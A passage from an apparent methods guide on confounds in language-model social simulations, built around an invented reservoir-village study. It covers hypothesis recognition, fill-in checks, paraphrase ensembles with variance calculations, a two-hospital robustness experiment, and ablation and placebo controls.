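The unblinded prompt changes three things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about randomisation. It mentions the random draw, gives the range of prices, and changes the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' behaviour. The range ran from zero to twice the regular price, so its midpoint was the regular price. A researcher could test each change separately, starting with a customer who learns only that the price is random.

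The change of role from participant to forecaster may matter most. In Zheng and colleagues' 30 classic experiments, the best net directional score was 0.847 when a model predicted the direction of an effect, and 0.453 when models played the participants and the researchers computed the effect from their actions. The forecasting score may be higher partly because a model can remember the published result of a classic study. But if unblinding works by turning the model into a forecaster, better results are not evidence that the simulated customer has improved.

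The roles of participant and forecaster are harder to swap in a simulated village. The program could prompt the model to forecast Marta's next withdrawal instead of prompting it to act as Marta, and the run would continue much as before. If the program prompted the model to forecast the final outcome, the run would be unnecessary.

### When the model recognises the experiment

A model that knows the design may also guess the hypothesis. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025; September 2026 version) reviews 576 language-model social simulations against six standards, one of which is that agents shouldn't know what the experiment is about. For the review, six current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read each study's instructions and tried to infer its aim. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases overall, and in about 91% for simulations of public goods and shared resources, which would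 include a reservoir simulation.

An earlier pilot with older models gave 50.8%, and the paper concludes that the problem grows with capability. The pilot covered a different and much smaller set of studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. Also, a model that recognises an aim when asked may not act on it during a run.

One of the paper's reproductions comes closer to showing an influence on behaviour. It concerns balance theory, the psychologist Fritz Heider's 1940s idea that, among three people, the enemy of my enemy is my friend. When the prompt listed who liked whom, agents often named Heider's theory in their reasoning, and 60.7% of the outcomes were balanced. In a redesigned version, agents with more varied profiles had to work out the relationships from conversation, and the figure fell to 34.4%. Hiding the relationships concealed the theory, but it also made the task harder.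 Some of the fall could come from agents misjudging who was friends with whom, which would prevent them from balancing the group even if they tried.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. To remove the ambiguity, the prompt has to state how the treatment was assigned, but not what the researcher expects. In the invented study, the scenario for both conditions could explain that the district drew lots to decide which villages would list their withdrawals, and that the private village wasn't drawn. The lottery then gives every villager a reason for the list that implies nothing about past theft, and the model stays in the role of a villager. Mentioning a lottery might still help a model recognise an experiment, so the researcher should also run the study without it.

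### A game master that fills gaps

A memory that the model invents for a simulated shopper lasts only until the answer is complete, but in a multi-agent run the game master can write its assumptions into the shared world, where they affect every agent.

Suppose a game master narrates life in the invented village between rounds, and its description of the world contains the words "withdrawals are posted publicly". Those words can affect every event it writes. It might mention cracked mud around the reservoir, because public lists suggest scarcity, or an official with a notebook, because they suggest surveillance. The program adds the official to the description and tells the villagers about him. The villagers then draw less water, and the researchers attribute the drop to the notice, although the official may have contributed to it.

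It matters whether a villager or the game master makes the inference. If Marta reads the list and concludes that water must be scarce, her belief is a consequence of the notice, and a real villager might think the same. The researcher should leave that belief alone, like any other effect of the treatment. But if the game master makes the mud crack, it has changed the village itself, because a notice can't dry out a reservoir. The shopping experiment had no such distinction, since one model supplied both the customer's beliefs and the facts of the store.

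Sometimes the claim determines what counts as part of the treatment. If the district would also send inspectors wherever it posts lists, the official is part of the policy and belongs in the description of the treatment. If the claim is about the list alone, the official should not be at the pump.

### Asking what the model filled in

In a fill-in check, researchers ask the model for the unstated facts under each condition and compare the answers. Gui and Toubia did this with past prices. Lin and colleagues adapted the check from epidemiology, where an outcome that the treatment can't affect is called a negative control outcome. A good question is about something that was fixed before the treatment and could plausibly affect the result.

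For the village, the researcher takes the exact text that an agent or the game master would receive at the start of round one, adds one multiple-choice question and collects, say, 100 answers per condition. Each question goes to a fresh copy, so that one answer can't influence the next, and none of the answers enters a real run. This invented table shows what the results might look like.

| Share answering "yes" | Private | Public | Difference |
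|---|---|---|---|
| Was the reservoir lower than usual before round one? | 30% | 55% | 0.25 |
| Has anyone stolen water here before? | 20% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Does an official check the pump? | 10% | 35% | 0.25 |
| Have the villagers known each other for years? | 85% | 84% | 0.01 |

With more than two possible answers, Lin and colleagues use the total variation distance, which adds up the differences in the share of each answer z and halves the sum:

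TVD = ½ Σ |P(z | public) − P(z | private)|

Total variation distance runs from 0, when two conditions give the same distribution of answers, to 1, when their answers never overlap. For a yes-or-no question, it is the difference in the table's last column. Sampling usually produces a distance above zero even when the conditions don't truly differ. With 100 answers per condition and a true even split in both, the distance would average about 0.06, so the 0.01 in the table is no evidence of an effect, while the 0.40 is far larger than chance would be expected to produce. Comparing two batches from the same condition shows how much difference to expect by chance.

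Other variables can shift even when a model's answers to check questions look similar across conditions. For some models in the book conversations, answers to demographic questions differed little between conditions while the estimated effect kept changing, so the questions had probably missed whatever was shifting. Questions can also suggest a shift that isn't there. One about theft, for example, may prompt the model to invent a history that would never have influenced a withdrawal.

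A researcher can test whether a shifted fact matters by stating it in both conditions and checking whether the effect of the notice changes. In the invented numbers above, stating that there had been no theft would reduce the effect from 0.09 to 0.05. Focalism could also change the effect, so there is reason to repeat the test with a past theft stated in both villages. If the effect is about the same in both tests, and smaller than when the history was left unstated, entanglement is the better explanation.

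The first round offers another check, because nobody has drawn any water yet and there is no list to read. If the villagers don't know that a list is coming, the two conditions have the same text and withdrawals should differ only by chance. If the scenario announces the list, any early difference comes from the announcement and what the model infers from it. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, found effects of this kind in a simulation about the spread of cooperation. Contributions could already change in the first period, before agents had observed their partners, so imitation couldn't have caused the change.

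### A treatment with fewer implications

The best protection is to give the model less to infer from. In the invented study, the water level is a grounded variable, so narrating a drought cannot lower it. The researcher can also apply the treatment in code. Both villages have a notice board, and both scenario texts describe it in the same words. The program fills the board with names and amounts in the public village and with something irrelevant in the private one. The game master's instructions are identical in both conditions and do not contain the words "public", "monitored" or "transparent". If the game master doesn't need to know what is on the board, the program sends the list directly to the villagers.

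The list is still text, and a villager may wonder who compiled it. No single version removes every implication, so it helps to build the treatment in several ways. Each villager could find the amounts on a board, receive them in a letter or hear them read out at a meeting. If the share within quota rises about equally in each version, the connotations of any one object are unlikely to be the cause. However, all three versions could suggest that somebody in authority is watching, and similar results can't rule that out.

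Liu and colleagues show why relying on a single version of a manipulation is risky. They add a behavioural rule to every agent's profile as one sentence, write variants of the sentence, and check that each variant describes the same person holding the same attitude toward the same object. Even so, different wordings of a dislike of inequality could move cooperation in opposite directions. Moving a sentence elsewhere in the profile could also change its effect. Lin describes the underlying issue as the construct validity of causes, meaning whether a manipulation represents the variable it is supposed to. If one sentence lowers cooperation and another raises it, they can't both represent a dislike of inequality equally well, unless the effect depends on details that the theory leaves out.

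Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can apply a treatment without words by pushing that activity in a chosen direction during a run, which is called steering. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) compares steering with persona prompts for traits such as a taste for risk. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a direction linked to generosity in a game where one player divides a sum of money. Steering in the same direction also raised contributions to a common pot and investments in a partner.

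Steering could make Marta greedier without using the word "greedy", which has its own associations. But steering is not inherently better at isolating a trait, since a direction that affects several games may change more than the trait it is named after. The altruism study therefore tested steering on puzzles with numerical answers but no social content, to see whether it merely shifted numbers. Steering suits traits better than events, because a notice about withdrawals needs words or figures to tell the villagers how much their neighbours withdrew.

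### Prompt language and cultural identity

Changing the language of a simulation also changes other variables, which are easy to overlook. A researcher comparing cultures might run the invented village once in English and once in a careful Lithuanian translation, but differences in the results could have causes other than culture. The Lithuanian text also suggests that the villagers live in Lithuania, with its climate, farms and history. The model was trained on far less Lithuanian than English, so the quality of its writing may differ. The translation is also a rewording, and any rewording can change the results.

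Stating the villagers' nationality separately from the prompt language gives the researcher four conditions, with Lithuanian and Irish villagers each in both languages. Comparing the languages for the same villagers estimates the effect of prompt language, and comparing the villagers within a language estimates the effect of stated identity. The second comparison still reflects what the model associates with Lithuanians, which may be a stereotype. Han and colleagues' experiment in five languages shows how cooperation varies with prompt language, but a difference between two of those languages wouldn't be evidence about the people who speak them.

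Changing the language of a simulation can also change what its questionnaires measure. Before psychologists compare questionnaire scores across languages, they test for measurement invariance, meaning that the questions measure the same thing in each group. The weakest form requires only that the same questions belong together in both groups. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) points out that without even this form, scores from two language samples aren't directly comparable, and that simulated respondents have two sources of this problem, their mostly English training and the translated survey. In the village, this would undermine a comparison of the villagers' ratings of how much they trust one another. A count of withdrawals within quota is safer, because 100 litres is the same amount of water in both languages.

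## Building and analysing a paraphrase ensemble

Even when a treatment is carefully isolated, different researchers would word the simulation's text differently. A study can allow for this by estimating the treatment effect over a paraphrase ensemble, which is a set of wordings intended to mean the same thing. In the invented village, the researcher could describe the scenario in twelve ways, run each version with and without the public notice, and get twelve estimates of the notice's effect.

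### Origins in model testing and psychology

People who test language models call the technique multi-prompt evaluation. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, producing an average of more than 200 versions per task. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one valid paraphrase and ninth under another. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's average performance by 28% and raised a larger one's by 46%.

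Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing models on many paraphrases and choosing a summary statistic that suits the purpose. For example, a company that can pick its own prompt may care most about a model's best result. A simulation usually has no best wording to pick, so the researcher needs the average and the spread across paraphrases.

The models in that study are old, but the method is still used. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, gave each model 2,131 prompts, with up to ten versions of each question.

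Psychologists had a similar idea earlier, called stimulus sampling. If a study of tall and short job candidates uses one photograph of each, a difference in ratings might be due to height or to anything else that differs between the two people. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, stress that this threatens construct validity as well as generalisation, because the single photograph may not represent height at all. Clifford and Rainey (2025), in *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, describe a version for survey experiments in which researchers draw a random sample of topics, run the same experiment on each, and combine the results in a statistical model that also estimates how much the effect varies across topics. A paraphrase ensemble does this with wordings instead of topics.

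### Writing the wordings

The researcher starts by listing the blocks of text that can be reworded without changing the village. In the invented study, these are the setting, the personas, the statement of the quota, the request for a withdrawal, and the caption above the list of names and amounts. The numbers, the rules in code and the order of turns stay the same. Within each wording, the public and private villages share every sentence except those that make up the treatment.

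Four versions of each of the five blocks give 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations. The researcher draws twelve at random, so the claim is about a defined population of wordings, the full set of 1,024.

A language model can write the paraphrases. Asking for particular kinds of change, such as a different order of clauses or a switch from active to passive, helps because a model told only to paraphrase may keep making the same kind of edit. The kind of change made in each paraphrase is also worth recording. In a test of social bias, *Say It Another Way* (2025) found that switching the grammatical voice lowered accuracy by 7.3% on questions about disability and raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation, and that averages over all the paraphrases hid such differences.

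The researcher also needs a plan for blocks that the model fails to rewrite. *The LALA Benchmark* had two questions for which the model repeatedly produced no usable rewrite, so it used a fixed rule that reversed pairs of capitalised words joined by "and". This kept the questions in the study, but swapping two names is a weak test of sensitivity to wording.

### Checking that the meaning is the same

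Some rewordings will change the village. The following candidates are invented.

| Original | Candidate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Each villager has a quota of 100 litres a round. | The quota is 100 litres per villager per round. | Keep |
| Each villager has a quota of 100 litres a round. | Nobody may draw more than 100 litres a round. | Discard, because it forbids what the original only measures |
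| The list shows what each villager drew. | The list reveals what each villager drew. | Discard, because "reveals" suggests that somebody was hiding it |
| Marta has farmed here for ten years. | Marta, who lives here, has farmed for ten years. | Discard, because she may have farmed elsewhere |

Mizrahi and colleagues had a person check every generated paraphrase, accepting 90% for one set of tasks and about 84% for another. They concluded that future studies could skip this check, since removing the bad paraphrases barely changed how the models ranked. Skipping it is risky for a simulation. A garbled instruction may hurt every model and leave the ranking almost unchanged, but a paraphrase that makes the quota sound stricter could change how villagers respond to the notice.

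*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a good procedure for human checks. Three annotators independently judged whether each paraphrase set the same task as the original. Their instructions did not mention an expected agreement rate or hint at which answer would help the study. This was especially important because the annotators were volunteers from the researchers' own group. Of the 328 pairs, 319 (97.3%) were judged to keep the meaning.

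Software that scores the similarity of two texts is a poor substitute for human judgement. It can give a high score to "the list is public" and "the list is not public" because they share nearly all their words. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reworded instructions had an average similarity of 0.93, well above the common threshold of 0.80, but people who compared the same prompts rated them only 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task. The paper treats both figures as signs of equivalence, though 76 leaves room for differences that the software missed.

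A second language model can do better if its instructions spell out what equivalence means. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) prompts the model to check that two texts could replace each other in the same context, that they carry the same implications and assumptions, and that no constraints have been added or lost. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), human judgements of 1,072 pairs matched an automatic check between 96.9% and 98.0% of the time. However, people judged only versions that the software had kept, so these figures are little help in estimating how many good versions it rejected. An overly strict check leaves an ensemble of near-copies, which will make almost any result look stable.

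Those studies compared fairly short questions and instructions, and a village scenario may run to several pages. It is easier to judge one block at a time and then read each assembled text once for contradictions. A workable rule for the invented study would be:

1. Three people who don't know the hypothesis compare each new version of a block with the original, and so does a language model that plays no villager.
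2. They answer two questions: do both texts state and imply the same facts, and does either put more pressure on a villager to save water?
3. A version stays only if all four say that the facts are the same and the pressure is equal.
4. The researcher fixes the ensemble before the first run and reports how many versions failed.

The judges need to see the blocks both with and without the notice, because a phrase such as "everyone knows the quota" may be harmless in private but sound like a warning next to a list of names.

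A surprising result is not a good reason to drop a wording after the runs have started. If the researcher removed every text under which the notice backfired, the remaining texts would agree perfectly, but only because of the removal. Even with a strict rule, some pairs of wordings will remain disputable, such as "knows" and "learns" in the epidemic simulation. The researcher can leave these out of the ensemble and test them separately.

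### How many wordings a study needs

Every wording has to be used in both conditions, with and without the notice. If some wordings were used only with the notice and others only without it, thrift caused by a wording would look like an effect of the notice.

Let W be the number of wordings and R the number of runs per wording in each condition. For wording w, the estimated effect d_w is the average of its R public runs minus the average of its R private runs. This estimate differs from the overall average effect partly because the true effect varies across wordings, with standard deviation σ_τ, and partly because the runs vary by chance, with standard deviation σ_r.

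An average of R runs has a variance of σ_r²/R. Subtracting one such average from another adds their variances, so chance contributes 2σ_r²/R. The variance for one wording is therefore

Var(d_w) = σ_τ² + 2σ_r²/R

Averaging over W independently drawn wordings divides this by W:

Var(average effect) = σ_τ²/W + 2σ_r²/(WR)

The second term depends on the total number of runs, but the first shrinks only when the study adds wordings. Suppose σ_τ is 0.15, σ_r is 0.20 and the researcher can make 240 runs. Then WR is 120 however the researcher divides them among wordings, so the second term is always 2 × 0.04 / 120 = 0.00067. The standard error is the square root of the whole variance.

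| Wordings | Runs per wording in each condition | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.152 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.079 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.050 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.035 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.029 |

A study with one wording would report a standard error of √0.00067, or 0.026, instead of 0.152, because its data contain no variation between wordings and the usual calculation uses only the second term. This standard error is correct for the effect under that one wording, but almost six times too small for the average effect over wordings. If effects are normally distributed across wordings, the study's 95% interval would contain the average effect only about 26% of the time.

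Ten times as many runs would make this worse, because the reported standard error would fall to 0.008 while the true one stayed at 0.150. *When Stability Fails* (2026) shows the same pattern in models given identical genetic data and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes. Each prompt could give very stable lists over repeated runs, but for some models two similar prompts produced lists with few genes in common.

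Clifford and Rainey measured how much effects vary across topics in a survey experiment on whether people follow their party's position. From that spread, they calculated that with 1,000 respondents and one randomly chosen topic, a 95% interval contains the average effect across topics 72% of the time. Intervals from simulations can contain the average much less often. Sampling error keeps the interval from a 1,000-person survey fairly wide, but researchers can run a simulation enough times to nearly eliminate sampling error. The interval is then narrow even though the choice of wording remains as the main source of error.

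Piloting can also add bias, because a researcher who adjusts a prompt until the notice "works" is selecting a wording with a large effect. In Clifford and Rainey's example, a researcher who chose a topic whose effect is one standard deviation above average would declare a positive average effect about 33% of the time when the true average was zero, instead of the intended 2.5%.

The formula needs a value for σ_τ before the study starts, and results from other studies are a poor guide. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) gave simulated participants three equivalent prompts in two experiments. The score for DeepSeek V3.2 varied by 1.3 percentage points across prompts in one experiment and 13.3 in the other. A small pilot with five or six wordings of the actual scenario gives a better estimate, as long as the researcher doesn't use the pilot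 to choose among the wordings.

In the table, 120 wordings with one run each give the smallest standard error, but this design requires checking 120 texts and can't separate the effect of a wording from chance variation between runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) likens judging a prompt by one output to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, and warns that it can exaggerate how much prompts matter. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variation in test scores into parts due to the question, the prompt and the run, and treats its simpler estimate of the prompt's part as an upper bound because it includes some variation between runs. Separating wording effects from chance requires at least two runs per wording in each condition, and ten give a usable estimate for each wording. Pairing public and private runs can also reduce the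 chance component, but it doesn't reduce σ_τ.

### Reporting more than the average

Suppose the twelve-wording version of the invented study produces these effects of the notice, from largest to smallest:

0.32, 0.29, 0.24, 0.20, 0.16, 0.12, 0.08, 0.03, −0.02, −0.07, −0.15, −0.24

The twelve estimates have a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.176, so the standard error is 0.176/√12 = 0.051. With only twelve wordings, a 95% interval should use the t distribution, which gives −0.03 to 0.19.

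The 0.176 overstates the spread of the true effects because it includes chance variation. Chance contributes 2 × 0.20² / 10 = 0.008 to the variance, and subtracting it gives an estimated σ_τ of √(0.0309 − 0.008), or about 0.15, nearly twice the mean effect of 0.08. If the simulation were reused with a new text, the effect would typically differ from 0.08 by about 0.15.

Four of the twelve wordings reverse the sign, but chance also inflates the share of reversals. If the notice raised the share within quota by exactly 0.08 under every wording, about 19% of the estimates would still be negative with ten runs per condition, and about 31% with three runs, as in the forty-wording design. So although many wordings with few runs each are best for estimating the average effect, it is better to use fewer wordings with more runs each to find reversals. In the list above, each estimate has a standard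 error of 0.09 from chance alone, so only −0.24 is far below zero, and it is probably exaggerated by chance because it is the lowest of twelve estimates.

*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) recommends a graph that sorts the effects by size and adds a curve showing the pattern expected if every version had the same true effect. Simonsohn applied it to a psychology experiment about when it is acceptable to reveal somebody's secret misdeed. On average, people found it more acceptable if the misdeed was intentional, but nearly half of the 20 stories showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to get the man help, which is a different motive from the one the experiment was about.

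An average effect can also be small because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. A post on the blog Data Colada reanalyses acceptance rates for profiles with matched photographs of Black and White men. The White photograph had an average advantage of 3 percentage points, but across 197 pairs the difference ranged from 25 points in its favour to 17 points against it.

In a paraphrase ensemble, the wordings with the most extreme results are the ones to reread first. If the notice backfires only when the caption says "top users", the word "top" may have led the agents to treat the list as a competition. This would be a hypothesis to test in new runs, because the researcher formed it after seeing the results.

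The researcher should also check the software that extracts the outcome. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts came from rigid scoring rules, which marked acceptable answers as wrong when their form changed. The differences between prompts shrank when a language model judged the answers or the rules were better designed. Villagers in the invented study answer with a number, which avoids most of this problem, but the program could still misread answers if one wording produces "about a hundred" more often. The researcher should fix this in the scoring code and rerun it on the answers from all wordings.

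### What the average means without a random sample

Most paraphrase ensembles aren't random samples, because nobody has a list of all the reasonable ways to describe a village. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) presents an efficient way to estimate a model's performance over hundreds of prompts, but leaves open how to choose those prompts.

*AfriSyCo* (2026) uses three families of prompts to estimate how much an assertive framing shifts models' answers. The effects were 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 percentage points, averaging 30.4. Resampling both the questions and the prompt families gave an interval from 20.7 to 42.0. The paper describes this interval as a sensitivity analysis, says that three families can't support conclusions about unseen prompts, and presents the 30.4 as an average over the wordings it tested. This caution was justified, since in a further test with native Twi,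 a language of Ghana, a paraphrase cut Qwen3-8B's share of target answers from 70.8% to 4.2%.

In the invented results, the interval depends heavily on this choice. If the claim covers only the twelve texts in the study, the selection of wordings adds no uncertainty, so the first term of the formula disappears. The standard error is then 0.026 and the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.13, so the researcher can say that the notice helped on average over these twelve texts. If the claim covers all 1,024 combinations, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.19 and the direction of the effect remains uncertain. Both statements are correct, but if a paper gives one interval without saying which claim it belongs to, readers may assume the broader claim.

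A random draw from 1,024 combinations represents only the versions that somebody wrote. If a model wrote them all and tends to use certain phrases, the average will be weighted towards those phrases. Twelve texts that share most of their sentences also contain less information than twelve independent ones, and a formula that assumes independence accounts for this only if the researcher drew the combinations at random.

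Simonsohn doubts that a representative sample should be the goal. He, Montealegre and Evangelidis argue for choosing versions that help to show whether an effect occurs for the hypothesised reason, and say that five to ten can be more than enough in many situations. On this view, researchers would pick wordings that rule out rival explanations. For example, one caption might mention the district and another the villagers' own committee, to check whether the effect depends on outside authority.

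That suits a claim about a mechanism. The strong version of the reservoir claim is about a minimum effect averaged over wordings from a stated rule, so it needs the typical effect and its spread, which this approach doesn't give. *The generalizability crisis* argues more generally that a statistical model should match what the researcher wants to generalise over, and warns that ignoring variation between stimuli can greatly inflate the false positive rate. A study can support both kinds of claim by drawing most of its wordings at random and adding a few chosen ones, which it analyses separately. Multiverse analysis is a broader technique that also varies the statistical analysis.

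### Two hospitals and five kinds of context

A simulation can also be stable across an ensemble for a bad reason. If the villagers drew 100 litres every round whatever the text said, all twelve wordings would give the same result, but only because the agents were ignoring the description of the village.

*A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel, 2026) proposes a criterion called selective robustness, which requires behaviour to stay stable when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and to respond as expected to changes that matter. The paper adapts this criterion from software testing, where the 2020 method CheckList combines tests in which the output should stay the same with tests in which it should change in a stated direction.

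In their experiment, an agent manages emergency supplies at Hospital A and chooses between TRANSFER, which sends a batch to Hospital B, and RETAIN, which keeps it. The manager of Hospital B faces the same choice at the same time. The points are the same as in the earlier repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and TRANSFER counts as cooperation.

The key difference between the regional and local worlds is one sentence about the institutions. In the regional world, a shared arrangement covers supplies across both hospitals, while in the local world each hospital has its own. The points are identical in both worlds. Before collecting data, Greiche and colleagues predicted more transfers in the regional world.

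They combined the two worlds with five contexts, each of which replaced the others at the same place in the prompt:

- The minimal context added nothing.
- Neutral padding described stock records, a daily form and an afternoon meeting.
- Generic social background gave the agent two assistants, a superior and weekly planning meetings.
- Descriptive grounding explained how the two managers were connected, how the shortage procedure worked and that it covered this decision.
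- Normative grounding kept the first two of those facts but said that the agent's role required it to follow the procedure.

Each combination appeared in four forms: standard prose, bullets, a table of labels and values, and alternative prose with reordered sentences. That made 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 prompts. Greiche and colleagues sent each prompt ten times to GPT-5.6 Sol and ten times to GPT-5.6 Terra, for 800 calls in total. They calculated the probability of TRANSFER from the probabilities that the model assigned to the first token of its answer, rather than by counting choices. The provider's default settings hid one of the two options in 339 calls, so they used midpoints for those calls. The missing values could change the summary measures by at most 0.49 percentage points.

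Surface sensitivity is the absolute difference in transfer probability between standard prose and each of the other three forms, averaged over those forms and both worlds. World responsiveness is the transfer probability in the regional world minus that in the local world, averaged over the four forms. The next table gives the regional-minus-local difference for each form, calculated from the published averages, with all figures in percentage points.

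| Model and context | Standard prose | Bullets | Table | Alternative prose | World responsiveness | Surface sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, minimal | 22.5 | 11.2 | 93.3 | 8.4 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Sol, neutral padding | 16.4 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 14.2 |
| Sol, generic background | 14.2 | 40.4 | 87.8 | 62.1 | 51.1 | 27.9 |
| Sol, descriptive grounding | 90.3 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 83.0 | 85.9 | 3.7 |
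| Sol, normative grounding | 96.6 | 77.6 | 99.2 | 94.5 | 92.0 | 3.9 |
| Terra, minimal | 36.8 | −18.0 | 52.4 | 83.2 | 38.6 | 19.8 |
| Terra, neutral padding | 18.4 | 10.8 | 60.9 | 4.6 | 23.7 | 15.4 |
| Terra, generic background | −4.5 | −43.8 | 41.0 | −1.1 | −2.1 | 30.6 |
| Terra, descriptive grounding | 61.4 | 78.6 | 72.9 | 15.9 | 57.2 | 13.2 |
| Terra, normative grounding | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 10.1 | 77.1 | 15.0 |

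Sol with either kind of grounding comes closest to selective robustness. With neutral padding, its surface sensitivity is also lower than in the minimal context, which would look like an improvement if only wording were tested. But with this padding Sol hardly distinguishes the two worlds, and in the table format it almost never transfers in either.

For Terra in the minimal context, results from a single form would be misleading, because alternative prose gives an effect of 83 points in the predicted direction and bullets give 18 points in the opposite direction. With generic background, three of the four forms give effects opposite to the prediction, two of them small.

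One rewording, the alternative prose, accounts for almost all of Terra's instability under normative grounding. In the local world, the transfer probability was 89.9% with this wording and at most 0.9% with the other three forms. The average effect of 77.1 is not typical of any form, since three have effects above 99 and the other has an effect of about 10.

The alternative text mostly reorders clauses, but it mentions the hospitals before saying that the two managers serve as supply contacts for them, so a reader might think both managers serve both hospitals. This ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because alternative prose also produced the highest local transfer probability with neutral padding, where that sentence doesn't appear, and the lowest in the minimal context. Changing one sentence at a time would narrow down the cause.

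Surface sensitivity measures changes in the level of transfer, not in the treatment effect. With generic background, switching Terra from standard to alternative prose raised the transfer probability by about 51 points in the regional world and 48 in the local one, so the treatment effect changed by only about 3 points.

The published intervals come from resampling the ten calls for each prompt, so they account for random variation between calls but treat the four forms as fixed. For Terra in the minimal context, the interval for world responsiveness is 29.5 to 47.9. Treating the forms as a random sample would widen it to about −29 to more than 100, which rules out almost nothing. The same calculation for Sol with descriptive grounding gives about 75 to 97, so four forms can be enough when their results agree.

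Greiche and colleagues present the experiment as a pilot, and it has several weaknesses. They reviewed the prompts themselves, with no independent raters to check that the four forms had the same meaning or that the descriptive text contained no hidden instruction. The experiment covers one scenario and two models from one family. The grounded contexts also include more about the difference between the worlds, so the stronger response may come from repetition rather than from a clearer link to the decision. Sol helped write the prompts and their variants before being tested on them, and its own phrasing may have suited it. The other manager exists only in the text, so the experiment doesn't test how a wording effect would develop once two agents respond to each other.

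The prediction is also debatable. An agent that cared only about its own points would retain in both worlds and fail the test without having misunderstood anything. A model could pass the test and still respond too strongly. If people were only slightly more willing to transfer in the regional world, a model whose transfer rate rose from 0% to 100% would represent them poorly.

Weak models often give stable answers when a prompt is reworded, but they also respond little to changes that should matter. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), a study of questionnaires given to language models, found that the answers of small models such as Llama-3.2-1B hardly changed when parts of the prompt were altered. The paper doesn't count this as robustness, because in the smallest models the assigned personality had almost no influence on the answers either.

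In the invented village, the change that matters must be one whose effect nobody disputes. It can't be the public notice, because the study is meant to measure the notice's effect, and requiring that effect before trusting the simulation would assume the answer. Raising the quota from 100 to 300 litres, and changing nothing else, should increase the share of withdrawals within the quota. Stating that the reservoir is almost empty should make villagers discuss the shortage. If the villagers don't react to such changes under most of the twelve wordings, a stable effect of the notice near zero is not evidence that publicity doesn't matter.

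## Removing and replacing parts of the simulation

A treatment effect that holds under many wordings still needs an explanation. Researchers often look for one with an ablation. They remove or disable one part of the simulation, such as a memory module, a line in a persona or the channel that carries messages between agents, and rerun the simulation. If the outcome changes, it depended on that part in that simulation.

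The same part can matter in one simulation and not in another. In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), teams of agents took an average of 731 steps to rescue 35 victims, compared with 718 without messages and 1,062 without memory. But in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), removing communication reduced coordination more than removing memory or reasoning did. The rescue task was probably simple enough to do without talking, so its ablation doesn't show that agents can't use messages.

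### What else a deletion changes

Deleting text from a prompt also shortens the prompt and shifts any text that follows. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) compares several memory settings in psychological tasks. A tenfold increase in prompt length was associated with a performance increase of 0.40 standard deviations, but each memory setting had its own prompt length. Length had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for memory setting. Because the two varied so closely together, separating their effects requires comparing memory settings at equal prompt length.

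A deletion also leaves a gap that the model fills. If Marta, in the invented village, remembers an earlier drought, deleting that memory leaves her past unstated rather than making her someone who has never seen a drought. The model may then supply another drought or a stock farmer with no particular history. *MemoryForge* (2026), which generates life histories for personas, found that removing parts of the process lowered most scores for staying in character. The score for avoiding toxic language rose slightly, apparently because the replies had become more generic. Ablating a memory may therefore compare a specific person with a generic one.

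### Placebo edits and replacements

A placebo edit matches the treatment in length, position and style but should not affect the outcome. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) used one with simulated financial agents given a mandate, a text that says how they should invest. Some agents received the mandate only at the start, others received it again at every step, and a placebo group received regulatory boilerplate of the same length in the same position at every step. The placebo agents behaved much like those that received the mandate once, while repeating the mandate changed behaviour about ten times as much as the placebo did.

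The direction of that change depended on the persona, so pooling the personas cancelled out the opposite effects. The pooled comparison between seeing the mandate once and seeing it repeatedly gave a p-value of 0.89, which on its own would suggest that repetition had no effect. But each persona had only five runs per group, so the sizes of the separate effects are uncertain.

Removing part of a prompt also shortens it, so a useful control is to replace that part with other text of similar length. *PsyAgent* (2026) replaced part of an agent's psychological profile with mismatched material in the same format, which kept the average prompt at 514 tokens. The agents still did worse than with the right profile, so the shorter prompt could not explain all of the loss in the original ablation. But mismatched material may contradict the rest of the profile, in which case some of the loss comes from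 the contradiction.

Neutral filler avoids contradictions, but it can have its own effects, as the padding in the hospital study did. Its position also matters. *RoutePrism* (2026) compares memories built in different ways and adds padding inside the memory field. In one test, the padding equalised both the prompt length and the point where the question began. The answers still differed between the memories, but the difference in accuracy was no longer distinguishable from zero.

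For Marta's drought, the researcher could run four versions:

| Version of the memory | What a comparison with the original estimates |
|---|---|
| Original: a drought eight years ago | – |
| A wedding eight years ago, told at the same length | What the drought contributes beyond any memory of that length |
| Nothing | The drought, the length and the gap together |
| "The reservoir has never run low in Marta's lifetime" | A drought against an explicit absence of drought |

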